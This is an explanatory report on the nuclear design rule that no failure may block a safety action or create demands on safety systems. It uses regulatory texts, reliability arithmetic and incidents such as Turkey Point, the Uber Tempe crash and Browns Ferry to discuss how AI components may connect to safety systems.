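# The rule that no system failure may block a safety action or trigger a demand on safety systems, and how it applies to AI

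## What the rule requires and where it is written down

In a nuclear power plant, control systems run the reactor in normal operation by moving control rods to hold the power steady, adjusting the flow of water to the steam generators and keeping pressure within a band. Safety systems act only when something goes wrong, by shutting the reactor down or starting emergency cooling. Designers of reactors and other hazardous installations follow the rule that no failure may block a safety action or create a demand on the safety systems. A neural network installed in such a plant has to satisfy the same rule, but the usual way of showing compliance is poorly suited to neural networks.

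The rule uses ordinary words in fixed senses. A safety action is what a safety system does when called on, such as dropping the control rods into the core. A demand, or challenge, is an event that requires a safety system to act. A trip is the automatic shutdown of a reactor or machine when a measured value, such as coolant pressure, passes a set limit. A failure mode is a particular way in which a component can fail. For example, a valve can stick open or stick closed, with quite different effects. An AI component is a part that acquired its behaviour from data, such as a neural network, inside a larger system. Engineers usually show that a design obeys the rule by listing every component's failure modes and tracing how each would affect the rest of the plant.

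### Where control ends and safety begins

Applying the rule requires telling the two sets of equipment apart, and the British nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), does so by function. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, defines a safety system as one that "acts in response to a fault to protect against a radiological consequence". Such a system has no part in normal operation, so in doubtful cases inspectors can check whether the plant could still run without the safety function. The guide illustrates this with a tightrope walker, who can cross without the net. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar definition that covers only reactors.

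A safety system includes everything needed for its safety action: the sensors that detect the fault, the logic that triggers the action, the rods or pumps that carry it out, and any supply of power, cooling or lubrication whose loss would stop them. A failed lubrication pump can therefore block a safety action just as a failed sensor can. Whether a device belongs to a safety system depends more on how it is used than on its type. An alarm is part of the control system if it prompts an operator to adjust a value within its normal range, but part of a safety system if it prompts the operator to take a safety action once the value has left that range.

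British documents call the remaining equipment that matters to safety "safety-related systems", a group that includes the control systems. The main job of such a system often has nothing to do with safety. It earns the label, ONR explains, because its failure "could threaten safety by placing a demand on a safety system". The second clause of the rule is thus already present in the definition. (The industrial standard 61508 uses "safety-related" for both groups, which confuses people who move between the two literatures.)

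### The two clauses

To illustrate the first clause, suppose the electronics regulating a coolant pump share a power supply with the circuit that trips the reactor. The pump electronics short-circuit, and a surge burns out the part of the trip circuit that should release the control rods. The plant keeps generating electricity with no visible sign of the damage. Some weeks later the pressure passes its limit, and the trip circuit fails to release the rods.

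To illustrate the second clause, suppose the controller of a feedwater valve fails and shuts the valve. The steam generators start to boil dry, the reactor can no longer shed its heat, and the safety systems shut it down. Even though they worked perfectly and nobody was hurt, the failure violated the clause because it triggered a demand on the safety systems, and each demand is another chance for them to fail.

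A single failure can break both clauses. For example, a pressure sensor that feeds both the control system and the trip circuit might stick at a low reading. The control system would then raise the pressure, and the trip circuit would not act because it relies on the same false reading. ONR tells inspectors to allow no credit for a safety system that depends in this way on the equipment whose failure causes the problem, unless the operator can show that the dependency cannot stop the safety system from working. Without credit, the analysis treats the plant as if it did not have that safety system.

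The rule is a summary of the main American, British, European and international requirements. None of them states both parts in one sentence, and they cover failures that block a safety action much more fully than failures that trigger a demand on safety systems.

### The American texts

In the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, the first clause has the force of law. The relevant wording is in Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy, the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. The appendix contains the General Design Criteria, which the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, added to the regulations. The criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants and serve as guidance for other types.

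Criterion 24 comes closest to the first clause. Designers must separate the protection system (the American term for the part of a safety system that detects trouble and starts the response) from control systems, to the extent that the failure of any single control component or channel "leaves intact a system satisfying all reliability, redundancy, and independence requirements". The same applies if a component common to both systems fails or is taken out of service. The two systems may therefore share components, but what remains after losing a shared one must still meet Criterion 21, under which no single failure may cause the loss of the protection function. For example, if a trip circuit needs two sensors to agree and one of its sensors also feeds the control system, the designer must install four, so that three remain if the shared sensor fails and two remain after a further failure.

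Criterion 23 covers failures of the protection system itself. If the system loses power, becomes disconnected or is exposed to fire, steam or radiation, it must "fail into a safe state" or into a state that the designer can justify as acceptable on other grounds. A common arrangement is to hold the control rods up with electromagnets, so that they drop if the power is cut. Criterion 3 applies the same principle to fire-fighting equipment. If a sprinkler pipe bursts or the sprinklers start by mistake, the water must not significantly impair the safety capability of other equipment.

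The second clause is much harder to find. Nothing in Criteria 20 to 29, which cover protection and reactivity control, limits how often a control system may place demands on the protection system. Criterion 29, "Protection against anticipated operational occurrences", covers events that designers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as a turbine trip or the loss of all power from the grid. It requires the protection and reactivity control systems to have "an extremely high probability of accomplishing their safety functions" when such events happen. Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as the accidental withdrawal of control rods. Both criteria govern the response to a demand, not how often demands occur. The nearest thing to the second clause is Criterion 13, elsewhere in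 the appendix, which requires controls able to keep the plant's variables within prescribed operating ranges. A plant that stays within those ranges places few demands on the protection system, though the criterion is not worded in terms of demands.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adds engineering detail in its Standard 603, which NRC guidance cites alongside the General Design Criteria. Clause 5.6 requires designers to keep redundant parts of a safety system independent of one another. They must also ensure that credible failures in other systems, and anything those systems do as a result, cannot prevent the safety system from meeting the standard. Clause 6.3 addresses the stuck-sensor problem, and it also assumes that a demand on the safety system will occur. Where a single credible event could both create the need for protection and disable the channels meant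 to provide it, designers must supply other equipment that the same event cannot disable.

The wording of the criteria above was in force on 8 June 2026, but the US NRC is rewriting its regulations under an executive order of May 2025. It issued a 553-page licensing proposal in July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and a further proposal followed in September. None of the ten changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) concerns the separation of protection from control. The first major reactor rule to become final under the order, in October, lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

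### The international and European texts

Requirement 64 of SSR-2/1, the IAEA's design standard for nuclear power plants, covers the rule's first clause, that no system failure may block a safety action. It requires designers to prevent interference between protection and control systems by separating them, avoiding interconnections or making them functionally independent. If both systems use the same signal, the equipment that produces it counts as part of the protection system and must meet that system's stricter standard.

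The standard addresses the second clause through defence in depth, which places several independent layers of protection between a fault and a release of radioactivity. The first layer prevents abnormal operation, the second detects and corrects it, and the safety systems belong to the third. Designers must minimise, or as far as possible exclude, failures that reach the third layer.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association states the first clause more briefly. Under one of its reference levels, which ONR reproduces in its guide, a failure in a system for normal operation "shall not affect a safety function". Another requires analysts to assume that equipment with no safety classification works only where its working would make the event worse. Analysts therefore cannot take credit for a control system that might mitigate the event.

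### The British texts

Britain has explicit versions of both clauses, in two separate places. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) guides inspectors who judge a plant's safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe enough. Most of the principles use "should" and are not law. The legal duty behind them is to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable.

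Principle ESS.18, on failure independence, reads: "No design basis event should disable a safety system." A design basis event is one that the designers must plan for, including earthquakes and floods as well as broken equipment. According to the commentary, safety systems should be physically separate and isolated from everything else and should "share no equipment or services". This is stricter than the American Criterion 24, which allows a shared component if enough redundancy remains.

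The second clause appears in two principles for control equipment, one stricter than the other. Under ESR.9, control systems should cope with normal disturbances, such as a change in how much power the grid needs, "without causing demands on safety systems". Under ESR.10, faults in the control systems themselves "should not cause an excessive frequency of demands on safety systems" or push a safety system beyond its capability limits. ONR gives a reason for the softer wording in its commentary on a neighbouring principle: nobody can guarantee that a modern complex control system will never operate spuriously. Operators should therefore treat major spurious failures as initiating faults, the starting points from which analysts work out what protection the plant needs. They should also identify the foreseeable ways that control system faults, including several at once, could cause a demand.

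Safety systems can cause problems by acting when there is no need, which engineers call spurious actuation. For example, an emergency valve that opens for no reason may leave the plant in a worse state than before. Under the 2014 edition, analysts should make a worst-case assumption about complex safety systems of the highest class, such as computer-based ones. If a common-cause failure (one shared cause that defeats several supposedly independent items) triggers a spurious actuation, they should assume that it has also disabled every other safety function of that system.

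### What the 2026 draft changes

The new edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), now out for consultation, brings the two clauses closer together than any of the other texts. Its principle EDS.22, on safety-related systems, gives them as the first two of four points for designers to consider, though not in one sentence. The first point is that "normal operation, faults or spurious trips" of these systems should not cause an excessive frequency of demands. The second is that there should be enough separation that "safety-related systems cannot adversely affect safety systems".

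The 2014 edition did not allow control systems to place any demands on safety systems in response to normal disturbances, and it used the word "excessive" only for faults. The draft merges the two cases and applies the softer limit to both. ONR may not intend to relax the rule for normal operation, but a designer could read the draft that way.

The nine-word sentence of ESS.18 does not reappear among the draft's principles on engineering design for safety, EDS.1 to EDS.22. Several other principles cover its ground:

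- ECS.4 asks for interfaces that ensure "any failure in a lower-class measure will not propagate" to a higher-class one, and it puts the isolating equipment itself in the higher class.
- EDS.6 asks that the principal system for an important safety function survive any single random failure, including one in its support services.
- EDS.17 discourages connections between a safety system and anything outside the facility. The 2014 edition restricted unavoidable links of this kind to one-way traffic; the draft asks only for adequate measures against the spread of faults.

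The draft says to minimise spurious actuation, whereas the 2014 text says operators "should" avoid it. Principle KP.6, near the front of the draft, is more ambitious. It says that any failure or mal-operation should move the plant towards a safer condition or produce no significant response, and that where neither is achievable, the plant's condition should at least change slowly. A plant that fully met KP.6 would hardly need the rule against triggering demands on safety systems, since its failures would rarely lead to danger.

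### How absolute the rule is

"No failure" sounds like a ban without exceptions, and none of these texts imposes one.

The words "credible" in IEEE 603 and "foreseeable" in the British commentary let designers leave some failures out of the analysis, but not merely because those failures seem unlikely. Under the ONR draft, discounting a failure altogether requires rigorous evidence, an understanding of the relevant science and a case that covers the most demanding conditions. Operators typically make that case only for robust passive structures, such as the pressure-bearing parts of a reactor's primary circuit. The American criteria similarly let designers ignore the whipping and jets of a ruptured pipe if NRC-approved analyses show that the rupture is extremely improbable.

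The rule is also limited by frequency, because ESS.18 protects safety systems against design basis events, for which ONR gives rough frequencies. An internal fault that creates a demand more often than once in 100,000 years may fall within the design basis, depending on its consequences. For external events such as earthquakes, the figure is once in 10,000 years. If the demand would arise less than once in ten million years, the plant needs no special safety system against it, provided that the operator has still done what is reasonably practicable. For accidents that could kill a hundred people or more, that threshold is once in a hundred million years. An operator cannot get below these thresholds by splitting one fault into many rare variants, because inspectors add together the frequencies of all the faults that need the same protection.

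The word "single" in the American criteria also narrows the rule. Criterion 24 covers the failure of one control component or channel at a time, so its wording doesn't cover two unrelated failures that happen close together. Several failures from one cause count as a single failure by definition, so a voltage surge that destroys four circuit cards is one failure. A shared flaw, such as the same design error in every redundant channel, is harder to deal with. Applicants must still address this problem, although the introduction to the criteria lists systematic, concurrent failures of redundant elements among the matters for which the NRC has yet to define suitable requirements, and names Criterion 24 as one of the criteria affected.

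"Excessive" is the least precise of these words, and neither the 2014 principle nor its 2026 successor gives a number for it. How many demands are too many depends on the harm that could follow and on how reliably the safety systems work. A plant whose safety systems fail once in ten thousand demands can tolerate more demands than one whose systems fail once in a hundred, so the same faulty controller might be acceptable only in the first plant.

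## How a failure can block a safety action, and what prevents it

A fault elsewhere in the plant can block a safety action at the sensors, in the trip logic, or at the actuators that carry out the action, for example by releasing the control rods. A barrier that stops one kind of interference may not stop another.

### Sensors, power supplies and isolation

Designers rarely rely on a single measurement for a trip. In one reactor design on file with the NRC, four separate sets of sensors each feed their own division of trip logic. In a similar design, also on file, all the trip logic in a division runs on that division's own power supply, so the loss of one supply affects only one division. Each division also receives trip signals from all four sets of sensors, because the logic has to count them. Under the common two-out-of-four rule, any two signals are enough to cause a trip.

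The counting requires connections between divisions that are supposed to be independent, so designers isolate those connections electrically. An opto-isolator, for example, turns the signal into light and back again, leaving a gap that a voltage surge cannot cross. Designers also separate the divisions physically so that a fire, flood or burst pipe in one does not damage the others. Neither measure stops false information, such as a wrong reading, from passing through the connections.

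A loss of power is the easiest fault to make harmless. In a de-energise-to-trip design, each channel (a sensor with the electronics that check its reading) must keep supplying current to prevent a trip, so a channel that loses power counts as a vote to shut down. Many sensors similarly signal zero with a small current, typically 4 milliamps, so that a broken wire, which carries no current, cannot be mistaken for a low reading.

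ONR warns its inspectors that the principle has limits, because designers can usually arrange for the most likely failures to have safe effects, but hardly ever for all of them. One of ONR's examples is a circuit that sends a stream of pulses while conditions are normal and trips the reactor by stopping them. If the circuit starts to oscillate by itself, the pulses continue whatever the sensor reads, and the channel looks healthy. ONR regards hidden failures of this kind as the greatest threat to a safety function, since only a deliberate test will reveal them. It advises testing redundant channels at different times, so that a fault common to all of them is found sooner.

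### A shared sensor that reads low

Suppose a reactor runs at 100 per cent power and trips when at least two of its four channels, A to D, read 110 per cent or more. Channel A's sensor also feeds the control system. The sensor fails and sticks at 90 per cent.

The control system responds by withdrawing control rods to bring the power back up. The reading stays at 90, so the withdrawal continues, and the true power climbs past 110. Channel A does not vote to trip because its reading is still far below the limit. The readings on channels B, C and D all pass the limit, and those channels vote to trip. Two votes are enough, so the rods drop. If channel B had also failed undetected, C and D would still have shut the reactor down.

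If B is out for maintenance when A's sensor sticks, the result depends on how the technicians took B out of service. If they bypassed it, B casts no vote, and the logic needs two votes from A, C and D. Since A is useless, C and D must both work. If they put B into its tripped state instead, it always counts as one vote to trip, and either C or D can complete the trip. But one false signal from any other channel will then shut the plant down.

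The differences are large. The following figures assume that each working channel has a 1 per cent chance of failing when called on, independently of the others.

| State of the channels | What a trip requires | Chance that the trip fails |
|---|---|---|
| All four in service | Any two of A, B, C and D | 1 in 250,000 |
| A stuck low | Any two of B, C and D | 1 in 3,400 |
| A stuck low, B in its tripped state | Either C or D | 1 in 10,000 |
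| A stuck low, B bypassed | Both C and D | 1 in 50 |

In this example the stuck sensor creates the demand, so the top row never applies. That row is also too optimistic because it assumes the channels fail independently, and four identical channels can share a design error or a calibration mistake. ONR therefore limits the reliability that can be claimed for a safety system without diversity (different technology doing the same job) to one failure in 10,000 demands, or exceptionally one in 100,000. Installing the same neural network in all four channels would add another shared cause of failure.

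### Bypasses

Technicians need bypasses to test and repair equipment while the plant runs. British terminology distinguishes several kinds, although plants use the words inconsistently. In ONR's usage, a veto temporarily takes a channel out of service, usually by holding its output in the state that does not cause a trip. An inhibit automatically removes a complete safety function as part of a normal operating procedure. An override lets an operator manually stop an automatic action. ONR says nobody should be able to override a system that shuts down a reactor or keeps it shut down.

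Two of ONR's rules for vetoes are that it should be impossible to veto more than one complete channel, and that a veto should never leave a system in which every remaining channel has to agree. A two-out-of-four system meets the second rule because a veto makes it two-out-of-three. A two-out-of-three system does not, because a veto makes it two-out-of-two, and one more fault could then block the trip. The rules cannot account for undetected faults. If channel B is vetoed while channel A's sensor is stuck, a two-out-of-four system that complies with both rules is in effect running on two-out-of-two.

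Limiting how long a veto lasts reduces this exposure. ONR asks for a maximum duration for every veto, built into the equipment where practicable, and for indications that keep operators aware it is in force. Technicians should use purpose-built switches instead of improvised wiring, and should apply the veto to each channel separately, never at a single point such as the final actuator. The IEC (2018), the international standards body for electrical equipment, added requirements on bypasses and voting when it revised its standard for the logic in safety systems.

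Test equipment left in place by mistake can act as an unofficial bypass. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors from the regulator ONR, calls for strict procedures against this, because the equipment can introduce dangerous failure modes that no one has analysed.

### Data links and trip settings

A digital link can fail by losing messages or by delivering messages that appear valid but are wrong, and a study for the NRC treats these as separate categories. Timeouts and checksums detect missing or corrupted messages, but a neural network's wrong output normally arrives on time, in the right format and with a correct checksum.

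The strongest barrier is a link that cannot carry anything towards the safety system. Where a safety system has to send data to equipment of a lower safety class, ONR tells inspectors that operators should consider a data diode or a similar device that enforces one-way flow. A simple version is a fibre-optic link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. In a diagram of its Spinline protection system, the French reactor company Framatome (2025) labels the non-safety networks as one-way fibre optics and shows separate fibre networks for the safety data. ONR also wants hardware isolation between a safety system and any tool that monitors it, because a short circuit in the tool could damage the safety system even if data flows only one way.

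Operators still occasionally need to enter new trip settings, for instance when the plant moves to a different operating regime. A wrong setting can disable a channel as thoroughly as a broken sensor can. If someone set the limit in the example above to 130 per cent instead of 110, every channel would work correctly but trip too late. ONR's answer is a purpose-built facility that accepts only values the safety case supports and displays the current ones. It would reject 130 per cent, but it cannot detect an unintended value within the permitted range.

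Software changes are controlled more tightly. The system should accept only a complete, approved program, and engineers should repair or modify safety systems off-line. ONR also says that a computer-based safety system should have no digital connection to any other network, even through another computer, unless the operator has shown that nobody could use the connection to gain unauthorised access.

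### Conflicting commands to one actuator

Some pumps and valves serve both normal operation and safety. The control system may command a valve to close while the safety system commands it to open. The American regulator, the NRC, calls the solution command prioritisation and defines it as selecting the command to send to an actuator "when multiple and conflicting commands exist". The NRC first published this as interim guidance on digital control rooms and in July 2023 added it to its regulatory guide on computers in safety systems.

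In practice, a small device in front of the actuator receives both routine and safety commands and gives the safety command priority. The Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) describes Westinghouse's version, the Component Interface Module, as qualified to Class 1E, the American grade for safety electrical equipment. The module needs that grade because every safety command to the actuator passes through it, so a fault in it could block them all. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, uses a comparable arrangement. Its ATLAS detector has a separate, redundant safety system that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*).

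The safety system's priority must also outlast the condition that caused the trip. If the pressure falls back below its limit a few seconds after a trip, a control system could in principle regain control of the valve and undo the safety action. ONR therefore says that safety actuators should stay in their safe position until a person resets them.

A priority device cannot settle a conflict between two safety needs. ONR gives the example of a car seat belt buckle, which is designed so that its most likely failures leave it fastened. That is safe in a collision but dangerous if the car then catches fire.

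### The Turkey Point sequencers

A fault at Turkey Point, a two-reactor plant in Florida, shows how a feature meant to improve reliability can block a safety action. The plant's operator, Florida Power & Light, reported it to the NRC in *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995). The plant had four sequencers, industrial computers that start emergency pumps and fans in a fixed order after an accident to avoid overloading the power supply. During a test on 3 November 1994, one sequencer received a genuine signal to start an emergency cooling pump and failed to start it.

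The cause was the sequencers' self-testing. Each one cycled through sixteen simulated emergencies, about one an hour. During each simulation, the software blocked the real start signals. A genuine emergency signal was supposed to end the test and release them. In five of the sixteen simulations, a genuine signal that arrived after about fifteen seconds ended the test but kept the start signals blocked, because the test signal had set a latch in the logic and the genuine signal then held it.

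With automatic testing on, each sequencer was therefore unavailable for about five hours in every sixteen, though only for accidents in which the plant still had grid power. All four sequencers had the same defect, so if their test cycles had been synchronized, all four would have been unavailable together about a third of the time.

*Meeting Summary* (Herschoff, 1994), a letter from an NRC director, encloses the company's explanation of why nobody found the defect before installation. The engineers had verified the logic while it was testing itself and while it was responding to an emergency, but had not reviewed the transition between the two. The company also blamed its own requirement for continuous self-testing, which had made a complicated interface necessary.

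An earlier warning came in May 1994, when a false emergency signal started all the equipment it should have except one pump. Technicians could not reproduce the failure. They replaced two relays they suspected, and the system passed its next tests. Once engineers understood the defect, they could reliably reproduce the May failure on a simulator.

No accident happened while the defect was present, and the company estimated that the defect had raised the yearly risk of damage to the reactor core by only 3.2 per cent. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that operators would have noticed that the pumps were not running and started them by hand. After the largest pipe break, they would have had about four minutes to do so. Six crews tried this on a simulator within two days of the discovery, and in the relevant scenarios the slowest took 3 minutes 15 seconds. In routine training the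 previous summer, on a somewhat different scenario, crews had needed four to five minutes to get all the required equipment running, so operators may have had little or no time to spare in a real accident.

The immediate remedy was to switch off the self-testing, because the sequencers could work without it. ONR's current guidance also warns of a significant danger that self-tests will interfere with a safety function when one processor carries out both. Under that guidance, the safety analysis has to cover the testing software as well.

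### The Uber test vehicle

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was that the human operator was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators.

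In the nuclear rule's terms, the automated driving system was the control system. The nearest thing to a safety system was Volvo's own collision avoidance, which could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake automatically. It worked whenever a person drove the car but switched off when the automated system took over.

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for removing the protection whenever the experimental controller was running. Both correspond to routes that nuclear designers guard against. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems. Separate frequencies and a priority device would have dealt with these problems. Removing the protection instead was an inhibit in ONR's sense and the reverse of what the first clause requires.

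Uber's system had its own emergency response, with a built-in delay. It first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

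During that second the car travelled about 19 metres. When the second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard because its design allowed hard braking only if that could prevent the collision altogether. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done. Automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In the other three, the car would have struck her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the exact count deserves some caution. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection and increased the risk, and this finding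 does not depend on the exact count. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving.

### Which connections an AI component may have

Read-only access is the easiest connection to justify. An AI component that receives data from a safety system through an isolated one-way link cannot block a safety action through that link, whatever it does. The component needs its own power supply and processor, and the isolating equipment has to meet the safety system's standard. It can also share a sensor with the safety system if enough channels remain when that sensor fails, as in the example above. It could still block a safety action indirectly, for example if an operator follows its bad advice.

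The first clause also allows an AI component to run equipment that the safety system uses, such as a pump, provided that a safety-grade priority device gives the safety command precedence. Proof that the clause is met then depends largely on the device, which is simple enough to test thoroughly. The AI component must also be unable to damage the pump in normal use, because a broken pump can't carry out the safety command.

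An AI component might also request a trip. If its request can only add to those of the existing channels and never cancel one, it cannot prevent a trip that they request, although it may cause needless ones. If the AI component instead replaces one of the four channels, its failure to vote leaves the system with one fewer working channel. The component is then part of the safety system and must meet that system's standards. Even where a safety system merely shares parts with another system whose failure would not cause the fault in question, ONR normally credits the safety system with no better than about one failure in ten demands. One of its reasons is that later changes to the other system may inadvertently affect the safety system. Developers often make such changes to AI components by retraining and updating them.

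Very little write access could be justified for an AI component. It could adjust a trip setting only within a range where every value gives adequate protection, and the safety analysis would have to assume the worst value in that range. Permission to bypass channels would be much harder to defend. In the shared-sensor example, a component that bypassed any sensor it classified as faulty might remove the three good channels and keep the one stuck at 90 per cent. Permission to delay a trip while checking for a false alarm would let the component temporarily block the trip, so the safety case would have to show that the plant stays safe during the delay.

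## How a failure creates demands on safety systems, and what that costs

A demand on the safety systems counts against the design even if they meet it, because each demand carries a small chance that they will fail, and those chances add up over the life of the plant.

If the safety system's own failures have nothing to do with whatever causes the demands, the calculation is a single multiplication:

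accident frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The last term is the chance that the safety system does not work when called on. Take a reactor with 0.7 demands a year and safety systems that fail once in 10,000 demands. It will have 0.00007 accidents a year, or one in about 14,000 years. The operator then puts an AI component in charge of the feedwater, and its mistakes add 0.5 demands a year. The total rises to 1.2 demands and the accident frequency to 0.00012 a year, or one in about 8,300 years. Nobody has touched the safety systems, yet accidents have become 70 per cent more frequent. ("Accident" here means only that the plant needed protection and did not get it. Whether radioactivity escapes depends on further barriers, such as the containment building.)

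ONR limits demands on safety systems for the same reason. *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023), ONR's guide for inspectors, describes the demand rate as "a direct contributor to the resulting accident frequency", even though safety rests mainly on the safety systems.

To cancel the AI component's effect, the operator could remove 0.5 demands a year from elsewhere in the plant, or improve the safety systems until they fail only once in about 17,000 demands. ONR normally doesn't let an operator claim that much reliability without diversity, so the operator might have to pay for a second safety system built on different technology.

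Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand works best when demands are rare. Hidden faults build up in a safety system between tests, and the probability of failure on demand is an average over that interval. If demands come more often than tests, they start to act as tests, and the product overstates the risk. For systems with more than one demand a year, the industrial standard 61508 sets targets in dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per demand. The AI component in the example raises the plant's demand rate from 0.7 to 1.2 a year, which is above that threshold.

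### How often reactors shut down now

The figure of 0.7 is close to recent US experience. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on the trade website NukeWorker, lists 779 unplanned shutdowns at US reactors since 2011, 464 of them automatic and 315 started by operators. The fleet has about 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so each reactor has had roughly 0.5 shutdowns a year, including about 0.3 automatic ones. The worst year was 2013, with 69 shutdowns, or about 0.7 per reactor in a fleet that was then slightly larger.

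Shutdowns are only a rough measure of demands, because some shutdowns happen when nothing is wrong and some demands, such as a call for emergency power, can occur without a shutdown. Still, an AI component that caused 0.5 shutdowns a year would double the typical American rate.

The extra demands from the AI component might not attract much attention. The NRC increases its oversight when a reactor has more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year. A typical plant could stay far below that threshold even with the extra demands.

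NukeWorker calculates that, over the past five years, reactors took about 11 days on average to return to full power after a shutdown, which is a noticeable cost to the owner. Operators therefore have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to avoid needless trips. But the commercial reason can reduce safety if it leads them to make the plant slower to trip.

### Advice that wears out a turbine

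An AI component can raise the demand rate without controlling anything. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and its British and American counterparts (ONR and NRC), gives an example. An operator uses an AI system to analyse the turbine's maintenance records and decide which jobs can be done less often. The turbine gets less maintenance and begins to trip unnecessarily. Each turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip, because the turbine no longer takes the reactor's steam and the heat has to go somewhere else.

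The three regulators sort AI uses by how much a failure matters and how much autonomy the system has. They use the turbine example to illustrate the low-consequence end, where a failure seems to have little or no direct effect on safety. They argue that ordinary engineering reviews may miss the indirect effect. None of the barriers that protect a safety system from interference would help, because the AI system is not connected to the safety systems and instead affects them through a maintenance schedule and a worn bearing.

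The delay makes the problem harder to spot. If the tool cuts an inspection from every two years to every four, the first extra trips may come years later, when nobody connects them with the tool. Until then, its record looks excellent because costs have fallen and nothing has broken. A safety case for such a tool would need to estimate how each proposed cut changes the trip rate and limit the total change.

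### Browns Ferry 3, 2006

On 19 August 2006, operators at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shut the reactor down by hand after both of its recirculation pumps stopped. These pumps drive water through the core of a boiling-water reactor. Without them, too little water flows for the reactor's power level, and the power can become unstable. Plant procedures required an immediate shutdown.

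The pumps were sound. The NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) explains that the digital controllers that set their speed had stopped responding, and that a controller in the plant's water-purification system had failed at the same moment. All of these controllers were on one Ethernet network. On a basic network of this type, every device has to read every broadcast message, including those meant for other devices, so a flood of messages can slow or lock up a device. Tests at the plant confirmed that the pump controllers failed under heavy traffic, and that the existing network could carry enough traffic to make them fail.

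Investigators never established where the traffic came from. The purification controller may have failed and flooded the network, though information from its manufacturer suggested that the traffic had disrupted it too. The NRC (2007) confirmed in a letter to two members of Congress that the source remained unknown, but it ruled out a cyber attack, on the grounds that the control network had no physical or electrical connection to networks reaching outside the plant.

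The safety systems worked as designed, and the reactor shut down safely from 40 per cent power. But the NRC concluded that the event had "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems". The plant's owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting and later installed firewalls to limit the traffic reaching them.

The members of Congress had also asked how future rules would deal with dependencies between safety systems and other equipment. The NRC cited its existing requirement that failures elsewhere must not prevent safety systems from working. Browns Ferry had met that requirement, but its network had created a demand on safety systems, which the rule's second clause forbids. In its letter, the NRC cited no design requirement against creating such demands.

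An AI component on such a network could cause the same trouble even if its answers are good. Software that requests thousands of sensor readings a second, or repeats its requests whenever a reply is late, can overload older controllers that were not designed for so much traffic.

### Hatch 2, 2008

Unit 2 of the Hatch plant in Georgia, also a boiling-water reactor, was at full power on 7 March 2008 when it lost its feedwater, which replaces the water leaving the reactor as steam. The water level in the reactor fell, and the reactor tripped automatically. The level then fell more than five feet further, to about 90 inches above the top of the fuel, triggering two emergency injection systems on the way down. These restored the level, but the flow from one of them, the high-pressure system, oscillated until operators took manual control. The plant reported the sequence to the regulator within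 three hours, and it appears in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008).

The plant was still looking for the cause when it made that report. Three months later, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) gave an explanation in the *Washington Post*, based partly on statements from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology. An engineer had installed a software update on a business network computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was designed to synchronise data between the computer and the control system, and when the computer restarted, it forced the control system to reset. The company's technicians already knew that the business and control networks could communicate in both directions, but had not yet fixed the problem. The engineer did not know that the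 update would synchronise data between the networks.

The plant's own report gives measured water levels and describes a loss of feedwater, so the safety systems were almost certainly responding to a genuine demand. Krebs, however, reported that they had misread missing data as a drop in cooling water.

That demand also reached a safety system in poor condition. The NRC's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008) include a violation dated the day of the shutdown. Water had twice entered the lubricating oil of the high-pressure injection system, staff had not removed all of it, and the pump turbine's controls had corroded. The finding does not mention the shutdown, but the date and the part affected suggest that corrosion caused the oscillating flow. The NRC rated the violation as having very low safety significance. Even so, the sequence shows why a probability of failure on demand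 is never zero. The standby pump had a fault that went unnoticed until an office computer restarted and triggered a demand on the pump.

### How low a failure rate an operator may claim

Accident frequency depends on the demand rate, so a supplier could make almost any controller look acceptable by claiming that it rarely fails. Both the process industry and the British nuclear regulator limit such claims.

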